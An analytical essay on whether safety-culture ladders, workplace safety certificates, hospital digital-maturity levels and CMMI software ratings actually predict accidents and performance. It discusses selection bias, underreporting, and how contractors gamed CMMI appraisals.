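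For *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice*, Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch experts, six consultants and five scientists. The consultants usually assessed a company and then tried to change it, while the scientists usually assessed it and described the results. Neither group reported going back to measure the effect. Some said that clients do not ask for a follow-up or will not pay for one. Steijn and colleagues conclude that research has not yet definitively established whether safety culture and safety performance are related at all. They also note that the card-sorting exercise in Shell's Hearts and Minds programme, now a popular way to rate companies, was not originally meant for assessment.

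That history may explain some of the missing tests. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that the process of using a maturity model may matter more to its users than the result. If 20 people at a refinery spend an afternoon arguing about whether they are reactive or calculative, they may well discover that nobody reads the fault reports. That discovery is useful even if they settle on the wrong level, but a customer who sees only the level doesn't benefit from it.

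### Ladders that assume progress

Goncalves Filho and Waterson also object that the models present improvement as a steady progression from a bad state to a good one. They compare this to the "Whig" view of history as inevitable progress towards enlightenment. In practice, people's beliefs about safety can strengthen or weaken over short periods as workloads, budgets and policies change. A rating can therefore go out of date, and the model provides no way to estimate how quickly.

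Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues argue instead that culture is stable, so the culture of the squadron they studied can't have changed much in a few weeks. But later in the paper they describe safety culture as continually changing. If it is stable, the survey was wrong about the squadron in September. If it changes quickly, the survey may have been right at the time but was of little use as a forecast.

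The other complaint is that people who build maturity models describe reactive and proactive companies but rarely explain what moves a company from one stage to the next, or why that move should prevent accidents. Andrew Hale, whom Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote, wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether companies can move up the scale at all, and called for studies that follow companies over time.

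This criticism seems too harsh on Hudson, whose account of how bad news reaches managers explains why a more mature company might have fewer accidents. It also matters less to a buyer, who only needs a forecast, than to a company that wants to reach the next level, because a list of traits shared by companies already at that level doesn't show which traits came first.

Assuming steady progress causes problems even within a single rating, such as the one for rule-breaking. On Hudson's ladder, people at a pathological company break rules to get the job done, people at a calculative company follow them, and people at a generative company break them when safety requires it. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues noticed this and redrew their rule-breaking results as a curve, with the two ends of the ladder scoring alike. An assessor who sees someone break a rule therefore has to judge whether the person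 was reckless or wise, and often can't tell until the outcome is known.

On Snorre A, failure to follow the company's documents helped to cause the blowout. Then, according to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, the people who stayed on board violated several safety regulations when they restored the main power so that they could mix and pump mud. Restoring the power probably saved the platform, but if the gas had ignited, investigators might well have listed that decision among the causes of the disaster.

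### Few injuries, then an explosion

The most serious objection concerns major accidents. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it, and flammable vapour escaped and caught fire. The refinery's injury rate had looked good. In 2007, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel found serious weaknesses in how all five of BP's US refineries controlled these risks, including tolerance of serious departures from safe operating practice.

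Safety specialists distinguish personal safety (avoiding falls, cuts and strained backs) from process safety (keeping dangerous substances and energy contained). The two kinds of accident have different causes. Workers can prevent many falls by holding handrails and wearing the right boots. To prevent an explosion, a company has to maintain alarms and relief valves, replace corroded pipes, and make sure operators understand what the instruments show.

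Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 500 annual chance of an explosion. The managers start a campaign about using handrails and lifting safely, and fund it by postponing repairs to alarms. Injuries fall to 20, while the chance of an explosion rises to 1 in 50. Judged by its injury rate, the usual measure, the refinery has become twice as safe, although an explosion is ten times as likely. The refinery will most likely go many years without an explosion, and the managers won't be able to see their mistake in the injury figures.

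People in industry often picture accidents as a triangle, with a few deaths at the top and many minor injuries at the bottom, and infer that reducing minor injuries will reduce deaths. The inference is sounder when both have the same causes. Fewer slips on stairs should mean fewer fatal falls on stairs, but they are no reason to expect fewer explosions.

Deepwater Horizon followed a similar pattern. On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig, which BP had hired from the contractor Transocean, and 11 people died. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety performance,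 which makes sense only if one counts incidents and ignores their severity.

According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, reviewers also visited the rig to survey its safety culture in March 2010, about five weeks before the explosion, and judged it fairly strong in many of the main aspects of safety management. This is a third case of a good assessment shortly before an accident. As with the helicopter squadron, however, the details were more worrying than the overall verdict. About 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

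An assessment of safety culture at the Texas City refinery did give a clear warning. The US Chemical Safety Board found that consultants had surveyed and interviewed staff in the months before the explosion and reported that many feared a catastrophe. A collection of only the favourable assessments that preceded disasters would leave this one out. The consultants heard about major hazards because they let workers talk about them. A questionnaire about hard hats and housekeeping would probably have missed those hazards.

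Measures of personal and process safety can also diverge in the other direction. According to *RNNP*, from the Norwegian regulator now called Havtil, offshore workers in Norway rated safety culture lower in 2017 than before and serious injuries rose, while indicators of major accident risk improved. Researchers later interviewed workers about the decline, and more of them than before were worried that recent changes had made the work riskier. The workers may have noticed a danger that the indicators did not yet show, or the culture scores may have reflected their mood about job cuts and reorganisation. In either case, anyone who used the scores to forecast that year's major accident indicators would have got the direction wrong.

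This limits what the favourable studies of safety culture can support. The US Air Force and the Ghanaian gold mines had enough accidents to analyse because most were fairly ordinary. Even if a rating predicted such injuries perfectly, it might be no help in predicting an explosion. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) raised this question when it asked experts whether the indicators companies use are "demonstrably predictive of risk".

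### What proponents can reply

In response to the individual cases, proponents reasonably argue that a mature culture makes accidents less likely but not impossible, so some highly rated organisations will still have them. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues accept this and say that the accident was not remarkable.

One accident should change our minds only a little about whether ratings matter. Suppose there are two theories. In the first, highly rated squadrons have a 1% chance of an accident each year and the rest have a 2% chance. In the second, the rating means nothing and every squadron has a 1.5% chance. If we start out thinking the theories are equally likely and then see a highly rated squadron have an accident, the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to 40%. The change should be even smaller if researchers are more likely to write about an accident when the rating was good,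 as they probably are, because an accident in a badly run squadron is less surprising.

Some evidence on process safety also comes from larger groups. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) covers 28 offshore installations and 2,188 respondents at one oil and gas company. Installations with worse climate scores had more gas and oil leaks in the 12 months after the survey. Leaks are a much better proxy for explosions than minor injuries such as sprained ankles, because offshore explosions often start with a leak.

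Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, matched a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer to incidents in the year before and the year after. Employees' opinion of routine housekeeping was related to incidents that affected the environment in both years. The link with the later year supports proponents, but the link with the earlier one is a reason for caution. Earlier spills may have lowered the scores, as accidents may have done at the Ghanaian mines, and a site that had spills last year may go on having them for reasons unrelated to culture.

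These results are consistent with the inconclusive study of three close calls. Scores can be related to leaks across 28 installations and still be too imprecise for the manager of any one installation to use as a warning. An insurer with hundreds of sites could profit from a weak relationship that would be almost useless to someone deciding whether to fly out to one platform tomorrow.

Reviewers disagree about how strongly safety culture is related to accidents. The US National Academies cite several meta-analyses as consistent evidence that a better safety culture reduces accidents and injuries. Cooper (2016), in *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct*, concludes that surveys of attitudes and climate have a weak relationship with safety outcomes, or none. Both could be right, because a correlation of −0.15 in study after study would be consistent but weak. Cooper finds much stronger relationships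 for safety management systems and for what managers and workers do, and recommends that companies put at least 80% of their effort into these two areas. Cooper helped to pioneer behavioural safety programmes in Britain, and one of the two safety culture models supported in the review is Cooper's own, so this ranking deserves some scepticism. If it holds, it favours assessments of systems and behaviour over surveys of opinion.

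However, the argument from probability does not fully rebut the Dutch and Norwegian studies. Their main criticism was that the assessment gave good marks to the same things that investigators later found lacking. Bad luck can explain a rotor strike in a squadron whose crews deal well with distraction, but it can't explain a survey wrongly finding that they do. Proponents have to argue instead that the investigators misjudged the culture, or that one crew was untypical. Both are plausible for the helicopter, given how the team matched its findings. They are harder to argue for Snorre A, where the operator's own analysis found weaknesses in management and work processes as well as in one crew's decisions.

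Anyone who argues that a single accident doesn't count against a rating must also accept that a single accident-free year doesn't count in its favour. By the same reasoning, the case studies that consultants like to present are weak evidence. Testing a rating would require comparing many organisations over several years, which hardly any client has so far been willing to pay for.

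## Whether the rating or the kind of organisation that seeks it explains the difference

Suppose that, of 100 firms of equal size, 50 are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 50 are careless and have 4. A safety certificate that has no effect on injuries then becomes available. Forty of the careful firms obtain it, perhaps because they already have most of the paperwork, and so do ten of the careless ones. The certified firms average (40 × 2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 50 = 2.4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and the uncertified firms average 3.6. The certified firms' injury rate is a third lower, even though the certificate prevented no injuries.

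A buyer choosing among these firms should still prefer a certified one, because four in five certified firms are careful, compared with one in five of the rest. But if a regulator responds to the same figures by making the certificate compulsory, all 100 firms will pay for an audit, the average will stay at 3, and buyers can no longer use the certificate to find the careful firms.

Selection can also work the other way. Suppose certification cuts a firm's injuries by 20%, but 80% of careless firms and only 20% of careful ones obtain it, because insurers press firms with bad records to do so. Certified firms will average 2.88 injuries and uncertified firms 2.4, so certification will look harmful.

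Comparing rated and unrated organisations at one moment can't show whether the rating or the kind of organisation that seeks it explains the difference. Some of the software defect studies followed a single company over time, which avoids comparing different kinds of firm but provides evidence from only one company. Researchers who study safety certificates have had better data, with injury records for many firms from before and after certification.

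### Injuries before and after certification

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety and the basis for the current one, ISO 45001. The standard requires certain processes and procedures, not a particular injury rate. The researchers matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data on individual workplaces.

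They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, their cases fell by an estimated 20% more than they otherwise would have, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or do restricted work fell by 24%.

Toffel explains the method in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022), a brochure from a company that sells certification. The team matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared the two over several years before and after certification. Suppose, using invented numbers, that injuries fall from 5 per 100 workers to 3.6 at a certified plant and from 5 to 4.5 at its match. Whatever helped the match, such as safer machinery across the industry, would presumably have lowered the certified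 plant's rate to 4.5 as well. Its rate of 3.6 is 20% lower. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares only changes, a plant's long-standing carefulness does not count towards the estimated effect of certification.

However, something else may change at the same time as the certification. If a new manager arrives, puts guards on the machines and applies for the certificate in the same year, the method will attribute the effect of the guards to the certificate. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) followed 211 certified US manufacturers and found that safety improved by more than expected after certification, but so did sales growth, productivity and profits. Certification may help with all of these, or firms may tend to apply when their management is getting better in general.

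A buyer benefits from both selection and improvement. If certified plants started out 10% safer (another invented figure) and then improved by 20%, they would have 28% fewer injuries than uncertified plants. A regulator that requires certification would gain at most the 20% improvement. That estimate comes from roughly 300 workplaces, according to BSI, all of which chose to be certified, and a firm that applies because the law requires it may do only the minimum.

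Some firms that volunteer for certification also do the minimum. The Danish study *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* (2022) found that certified firms put more work into safety on average, but a small group did considerably less than firms without a certificate. Another small group had plenty of formal process but did little actual prevention. A buyer who relies on the certificate will choose better on average but will sometimes be badly wrong.

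### Alberta's Certificate of Recognition

Canadian provinces run a similar scheme, the Certificate of Recognition. In Alberta, an auditor scores a firm's safety management system, and firms that score at least 80% normally get a three-year certificate. Certified firms can save up to 20% on their workers' compensation premiums if they keep their claims down. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones by industry, size and year, and compared their injury rates from 2001 to 2015.

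| Type of injury | Certified firms before certification, compared with similar firms | Effect associated with certification | Certified firms afterwards, compared with similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 2% more (could be chance) | 14% fewer | about 12% fewer |
| Disabling | 8% more | 3% fewer | about 5% more |

The last column comes from multiplying the other two. For disabling injuries, for example, 1.08 × 0.97 is about 1.05.

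Unlike the American workplaces, these firms were no safer than similar firms before certification, so the simple selection in the opening example can't explain the fall in their lost-time injuries. Without matching, the certified firms would have looked even worse, because many came from dangerous industries such as construction. But McLeod and colleagues warn that certification may only be a marker for practices or other factors that reduced injuries around the same time, as with the new plant manager.

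The two rows count different injuries. A lost-time injury keeps the worker away beyond the day it happens. Disabling injuries include lost-time injuries and those after which the worker returns on lighter duties. Suppose a firm has 100 disabling injuries, 60 of them lost-time. If lost-time injuries fall by 14% and the total falls by 3%, the firm ends up with about 52 lost-time injuries and 45 on lighter duties, up from 40. The injuries may have been milder, or workers with equally serious injuries may have been given lighter duties instead of time off. McLeod and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for at least some of the change. Over the whole period, a buyer who cared about all disabling injuries would have gained nothing by insisting on the certificate.

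The later results, from 2011 to 2015, are more encouraging. Certification was associated with a 21% fall in lost-time injuries and a 13% fall in disabling ones, which is hard to attribute to lighter duties alone. The simplified certificate for firms with up to ten workers had little or no effect. Almost half of the audits for this certificate gave a perfect score, and scores below 100% were not associated with more injuries.

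Among larger certified firms, those with lower scores had higher injury rates. This is the nearest these studies come to comparing maturity levels. Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) describes the same pattern among construction firms in British Columbia, where those near the pass mark had clearly more injuries than those scoring at least 96%. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, especially hazard control and incident investigation. If the other eight do little to predict injuries, a staged rule that required all 14 could keep a firm at a low level for a weakness that hardly matters. These comparisons don't follow firms over time, so they can help buyers choose between firms but can't show regulators whether raising a firm's score would reduce its injuries.

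Other evaluations of the certificate had similar results. The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* reports that certified firms in British Columbia had 12% to 17% fewer serious injuries, but just as many claims for injuries that needed treatment without time off. IHSA's *New study confirms the COR™ standard's big health and safety benefits* (2022) reports a larger difference in Ontario, where certified construction firms had 28% fewer injuries. IHSA promotes the certificate there, so its summary deserves more caution than the underlying research by McLeod's team.

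### Digital maturity in hospitals

Neither certificate has graded levels. Hospitals provide better evidence on graded ratings because many are rated for digital maturity, which is roughly how far connected electronic systems have replaced paper and separate databases. But Duncan, Eden and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Dimensions of Digital Maturity in Hospitals*, found only two papers that compared such ratings with outcomes.

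One of these studies, *Evaluating the impact of organisational digital maturity on clinical outcomes* (Martin, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), covered 136 hospital organisations in England with 13.1 million admissions over a year. Each organisation had answered 133 questions about itself and received a score out of 1,400. The points add up, so this is not a staged scale either, but the study illustrates selection well. At first, organisations with better digital capabilities seemed to have slightly fewer deaths than expected for their patients. When Martin and colleagues allowed for 12 other characteristics, including staffing, size and how full the beds were, the link shrank by more than half and could easily have been due to chance. They found no link with readmissions or complications.

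Two links remained after the adjustment. Organisations with higher scores had more "harm-free" care, meaning no pressure ulcers, falls, blood clots or catheter infections. The difference was small, about 0.4 percentage points for a typical difference in score, and the average was already 93.8%. Higher-scoring organisations also had more patients who stayed unusually long, possibly because big teaching hospitals have both better computers and sicker patients. With five outcomes tested, either result could be due to chance. Martin and colleagues suspect that digital maturity is partly a proxy for how well a hospital is run.

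Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes*, used a true staged scale, the 0-to-7 EMRAM. They compared the levels of 1,026 US hospitals with their A-to-F safety grades from the nonprofit Leapfrog Group. Hospitals at level 6 or 7 had 3.25 times the odds of a better grade than hospitals at level 0. For example, if half of the level 0 hospitals got at least a B, about 76% of similar hospitals at level 6 or 7 would do so.

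This result supports maturity ratings less strongly than it appears to, because hospitals were rarely rated at the intermediate levels. Fewer than 20 were at levels 1 to 5, and Snowdon and colleagues left them out. Hospitals typically assess themselves once, score 0, and don't try again until they have reached level 6. A hospital that has made good progress but never asked for a new assessment may therefore still count as level 0. In effect, the study compared 162 hospitals that had chosen to have their success confirmed with 864 others.

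The grade and the rating also partly measure the same things. Leapfrog gives credit to hospitals where doctors enter prescriptions by computer and staff scan bar codes before giving medicines, and advanced EMRAM levels require both. So some of the association would exist even if no patient were safer. The top hospitals also scored better on safety leadership and nursing, which fits Martin's suspicion about well-run hospitals. The team included staff from both Leapfrog and HIMSS, the organisation that owns EMRAM.

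Infections are a better test because they are not part of EMRAM. Only one of five types, bloodstream infections from central lines, showed a statistically significant difference. Snowdon and colleagues report 21% fewer of these at advanced hospitals. By their explanation of the figure, it should be about 17%, and the label in their table implies that advanced hospitals had more infections, not fewer. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

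Following hospitals over several years is not enough if their ratings stay the same. *Impact of Digitalization on Performance of Dutch Hospitals* (Remus, Westra and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2017 to 2023 and found no significant link between reaching level 6 or 7 and finances, length of stay or staff absence. But most of the advanced hospitals had reached that level before 2017, so there was little change to study. The study did not look at patient safety.

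### When accidents lower the rating

Accidents can affect ratings as well as the other way round, as may have happened at the Ghanaian gold mines. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies of safety climate and separated those that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards.

For whole workgroups or sites, past injuries correlated at −0.29 with climate, and climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and it could easily be chance, since each figure is based on about ten samples. Because the two correlations are so similar, a researcher who compares this year's survey with last year's accidents, as many have, may be measuring how accidents change opinions.

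Counting only injuries that happen after the survey reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose climate has no effect on injuries, but past injuries lower the climate score, with a correlation of −0.29. Dangerous sites tend to stay dangerous, so assume also that injury rates in successive years have a correlation of 0.7. Climate will then have a correlation of about 0.7 × −0.29 = −0.20 with next year's injuries, only because both reflect last year's. That is most of the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found. If the correlation between years were 0.4 instead, the result would be only −0.12. Researchers can deal with this by comparing sites that had similar injury rates before the survey.

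One of their results is harder to explain this way. Workers' views of how committed managers were to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries but only −0.22 with earlier ones. If those views only reflected past accidents, the correlation with earlier injuries should have been stronger. The samples are again small, but the result gives some support to Hudson's theory that managers' response to bad news matters.

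A score that reflects last year's accidents can still predict next year's, but buyers could get the same forecast more cheaply by asking for last year's accident record. A rating is worth paying for only if it predicts better than that record. Its value as a forecast also may not last long. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. These periods averaged only nine months, while Alberta's certificate lasts three years.

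### When openness looks like danger

All of these studies rely on someone recording the incident. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons that include fear of discipline and the loss of safety bonuses. David Michaels told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated its survey of employers picks up between 40% and 70% of work injuries.

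Comparisons between sites are unfair when some record a larger share of their injuries than others, and one aim of a mature safety culture is to get people to report more. Suppose a highly rated site has 60 injuries and records 70% of them, while a poorly rated site of the same size has 100 and records 40%. The records will show 42 injuries at the first site and 40 at the second. The rating correctly identified the safer site, which had 40% fewer injuries, but a researcher relying on the records would conclude that the rating was useless or slightly misleading.

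Reporting can also change within a firm as it improves. The 20% reduction that Viswanathan and colleagues found is too low if certification leads workers to report injuries they used to hide, and too high if managers learn to keep cases out of the records. Their data can't show which happened, because the Bureau's figures come from employers. Martin and colleagues raise a similar possibility for hospitals, where better computer systems may change which harms staff record. Any outcome that organisations report about themselves has this problem, including incidents at AI companies.

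Severe injuries are harder to hide than minor ones, so it helps to look at the two separately. If reports of bruises go up after a new safety programme while amputations go down, better reporting probably explains the increase in bruises. If both go up, the site has probably become more dangerous. This check works only where severe injuries are common enough to count and the employer doesn't decide which injuries qualify as severe, as it partly does with lost-time injuries.

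### Separating the explanations

Random assignment is the surest way to remove selection. California randomly chose which workplaces to inspect for safety. ISHN's *Study: Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012) reports that this let researchers evaluate the inspections like a clinical trial, and that inspections reduced injuries without destroying jobs. Toffel and Johnson, who later studied OHSAS 18001, were on that team. Government inspectors can impose fines, so the result doesn't show that a voluntary rating would work, but it shows that a randomised trial is practical.

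A trial could take firms that have all applied for a rating and use a lottery to admit half of them to the programme now and the other half in two years. Both groups would then contain a similar mix of careful firms, firms with new managers and firms recovering from a bad year. Researchers would count injuries using hospital or insurance records, so that changes in firms' own record-keeping would matter less.

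The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose each firm has 100 workers and 3 injuries a year, and the programme prevents 20% of them. With 20 firms in each group, the expected totals over two years would be 120 injuries without the programme and 96 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in ten. With 200 firms in each group, the totals would be 1,200 and 960, a gap that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. Real firms differ from one another more than these do, so a real trial would need more of them. A regulator would also want to include firms that had not applied, for instance by introducing a compulsory scheme in some districts before others, with the order chosen at random.

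Buyers need a different, cheaper study. Assessors would rate a random sample of firms, including ones that would never have volunteered, and keep the results secret so that neither customers nor managers could react to them. A few years later, researchers would check whether firms at level 4 had fewer incidents than firms at level 3 that did similar work and had a similar past accident record. None of the studies of certificates or hospitals did this.

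## What happens when a rating wins contracts or approval

A company has little reason to cheat on a rating that nobody outside the company will see. Once customers choose suppliers by their ratings, a low rating loses the company business. It can respond by improving its practices or by gaming the rating, which means seeking a higher one for the practices it already has.

Gaming makes a rating less predictive even when many companies are honest. Suppose 40 of 100 software contractors actually work at level 3 and fail on 10% of their projects, while the other 60 work at lower levels and fail on 30%. If only the 40 hold a level 3 rating, a buyer who chooses a rated firm over an unrated one cuts the risk of failure from 30% to 10%. Then a large customer makes level 3 a condition of bidding, and 30 of the weaker firms get the rating without changing how they work. Rated firms now fail on (40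 × 10% + 30 × 30%) ÷ 70, or about 19%, of their projects. Choosing a rated firm still lowers the buyer's risk, but by about 11 percentage points instead of 20.

### A level as the price of bidding

The fullest record of such gaming comes from US defence contracting. Department of Defense evaluators at first determined a contractor's maturity level from 85 yes-or-no questions. *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 2009) calls this "astonishingly sparse" evidence for a label that could bar a company from federal contracts. Jesse Martak, who ran a software group at the contractor Westinghouse, told CIO magazine that it was easy to cram for the test (*Bursting the CMM Hype*, Koch, 2004).

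Bollinger and McGowan argued in 1991 that the grading was unfair and too narrow. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied that the Software Engineering Institute's instructions to evaluators limited how much the grade should count in awarding contracts. By 2009 the critics had softened their view and described CMMI as the best available set of necessary but not sufficient requirements for important software.

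The institute added trained lead appraisers in 1991, and Martak thought a good one was very hard to fool. But the rewards for a high rating were growing. Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002) reported that managers of major defence software programmes had to choose contractors with mature processes, which the defence department judged by criteria equivalent to level 3. Two years later, according to Koch, many other agencies insisted on level 3, and companies looking for offshore suppliers often wanted level 5. The defence department had no policy requiring a particular CMMI level (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, 2007), but many of its programmes asked bidders for one.

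### Choosing what the appraisers see

In the early years of CMMI, the appraiser and the company negotiated which projects to assess. Jeff Dalton, a lead appraiser, writes in *How many projects have to be included in our Appraisal?* (Ask the CMMI Appraiser, 2025) that once federal contracts began to depend on ratings, many companies used this negotiation to avoid adopting the model widely. A firm with 100 projects could offer just one. The Software Engineering Institute then set a minimum of three, which became the standard number, and Dalton still gets calls from companies that have already chosen their three projects.

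Defence officials saw the same problem. Mark Schaeffer, who ran systems and software engineering for the department, told a CMMI conference that the choice of projects to appraise was inconsistent and "influenced by appraised organization" (Schaeffer (2006), in *Achieving the Vision*). All the service companies that Koch interviewed claimed company-wide ratings, although appraisers had looked at only 10% to 30% of their projects.

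At levels 4 and 5, a company could also choose which of its activities to control statistically. Schaeffer and colleagues report that some companies chose only one. A company could therefore earn a high rating by keeping careful statistics on an activity that hardly affected its products.

### Preparing people and papers

O'Connell and Saiedian (2000), in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, list staff coaching among the practices that distorted ratings, along with unsuitable sample projects and answers deliberately made vague or overloaded with detail. David Constant, a lead appraiser, told Koch about a company whose managers had told every developer what to say. Constant stopped the interviews and began calling people in without notice. The company turned out to be very good and would have got its level anyway, so coaching does not prove that a rating is wrong, but an appraiser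 learns less from interviews with coached staff.

Companies can also prepare documents for an appraisal. Hayes (2006) reports in *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals* that, since 2006, anything an appraisal team relies on must have existed before the appraisal began. The rule suggests that some companies had been writing documents just for appraisals, though Hayes gives no examples.

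Paperwork can also be genuine and still have no influence on the work. *Roots of Process Performance Failure* (Charette, Dwinnell and McGarry, 2004) analysed assessments of 23 defence programmes. Most programmes practised risk management, but mainly for show. Staff identified risks but often did not tell the people who made the decisions, so a programme could have a list of risks to show an appraiser without using it to make decisions.

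### Finding an agreeable appraiser

In about 1994, an executive who wanted to bid for defence work asked two visiting appraisers, "How much for a Level 2?" One of them thought the company was clearly at level 1 and walked out. The other stayed, and the company got its rating. This is one anonymous person's account of an old event, but the Software Engineering Institute confirmed that it had more recently revoked an appraiser's licence for improperly awarding a level 4. Another appraiser, Frank Koch, said that some consultancies in China had promised clients a level and then expected him to award it.

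Nobody knows how common this was. At the time, a company could use a lead appraiser from its own staff, and the institute did not reveal which appraisers it had disciplined. Bill Curtis, who helped create the CMM, said in the TechTarget interview *CMMI* that some of the level 5 assessments he and his colleagues had seen were inaccurate, though he thought accuracy was improving. He also said that the model is not a quality standard, since a company with a mature process can still produce defects. Honest appraisers would fix the inaccurate ratings, but even an accurate rating would describe only the company's process.

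### Letting practice lapse

A company that deserves its rating on the day of the appraisal may not deserve it a year later. Schaeffer (2005), in *DoD and CMMI*, warned that companies tended to let their practices erode once they had reached the level they wanted. Ratings had no expiry date until version 1.2 of CMMI limited them to three years. Some suppliers in India were adding 50 or 60 developers a week, according to Koch, so within a few years most of their staff might never have taken part in an appraisal.

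Lapses also happen within a single project. Charette and colleagues say that a contractor may start at level 3 and fall to level 2 or 1 by the middle or end, under pressure on time and money. For example, programmes planned a full range of tests but cut them when the budget ran short, so errors reached the finished system. The contractor may have meant to do all the tests, so this need not be gaming, but the effect on the buyer is the same.

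### Whether the ratings still predicted results

The Defense Contract Management Agency asked its staff how programmes were performing and compared the answers with the maturity levels their contractors claimed. Schaeffer (2007), in *CMMI*, reports the results for up to 142 programmes. Maturity level did not correlate with cost performance. Programmes with higher-rated contractors seemed, if anything, to run further behind schedule, and neither cost nor schedule performance appeared to improve between levels 3 and 5.

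Another of the agency's findings suggests that gaming was not the main reason for this. In 85% of programmes, contractors followed their own defined processes with only minor departures. If most contractors followed their processes and still did no better at higher levels, the processes may have had little influence on cost and schedule. In *The Value of High Maturity to the Customer*, Phillips (2009) blames such overruns mostly on factors such as changing requirements, which a contractor's discipline cannot overcome. Phillips led the CMMI project at the Software Engineering Institute and had reason to defend it, but the explanation is plausible.

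The data could also have failed to show a real benefit. Only four of the 142 programmes had a contractor below level 3, so the agency could hardly compare mature contractors with immature ones. That is predictable when buyers ask bidders for level 3, and a rating that nearly every bidder holds can't help a buyer choose. The agency also recorded only the highest level each contractor claimed. A company at level 5 for software and level 3 for systems engineering counted as level 5, even if its systems engineering caused the delay.

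Cost and schedule problems are not incidents, and Phillips says the shortfalls at highly rated companies had less to do with product quality. The evidence on defects is limited. Reasoning, an automated software inspection company, examined 89 applications and found on average no difference in defects between companies that claimed a CMM level and companies that did not. Koch reports that those claiming level 5 had the highest defect rate. But when Reasoning sent the code back for repair and inspected it again, the code from companies with a CMM level had improved and the rest had not.

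The companies stated their own levels, so some of the claims may have been false. Automated inspection also finds mainly coding mistakes, which are rarely the most severe defects. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that an advertised level 5 predicts fewer defects. The studies that found large benefits followed projects inside one company, where making a false claim to the researchers would not have won any contracts.

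### What safety auditors miss

Dutch companies now face similar pressure. *Ladder tegen het licht* (2021), an article in Arbo by Robert Jan de Boer and Dolf van der Beek, describes clients that exclude suppliers below a minimum step on the Safety Culture Ladder. ProRail and the grid operator TenneT increasingly asked for a certificate, and the construction industry's governance code was due to call for one from 2022. A company that wants next year's contract needs the certificate before it can change its culture, which takes years.

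De Boer and Van der Beek worry that auditors may see an atypical day and have trouble judging how people handle exceptions to the rules, though they do not report any company faking its step. Managers write procedures for ideal conditions. Workers have to get the job done with missing tools or too little time, so they find their own solutions and become skilled at hiding them from safety staff. For example, a procedure might require two people to lift a heavy cover, while the night shift has only one person, who uses a home-made lever that the manager may not know about. On the day of the audit, two people lift the cover, and the auditor records that the crew follows the procedure.

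The lever may be dangerous, or it may be safer than the official method, so better compliance would not necessarily improve safety. De Boer and Van der Beek recommend asking workers when a task becomes difficult and what they do when equipment is missing. These are good questions, but workers have more reason to hide the lever if an honest answer could lose their employer a contract.

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) studied what investigators mean when they blame poor audits for an accident. They say little research has tested how well safety audits work. Bateman, of the New Zealand magazine Safeguard, summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that audits did not detect the weak signals that warn of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Accident investigations can show how audits fail but not how often, because they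 are a biased sample. An audit that finds a corroded pipe in time may prevent the accident that would have led to an investigation.

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance without justification. One way to detect this is to ask whether an audit would have had a different result at an unsafe site. Even if nobody cheats, an audit that passes 95% of safe sites and 90% of unsafe ones predicts little. If half of all sites are safe, a pass raises the probability that a site is safe only from 50% to 51%.

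### Safeguards

The owners of CMMI have responded to most of the complaints about it. Version 1.2 limited how long ratings last, barred lead appraisers from rating their own organisation, and required more detail about which projects the appraisers had examined. Companies seeking defence work had to publish that detail. Later versions replaced the company's choice of projects with a random sample from a list the company supplies.

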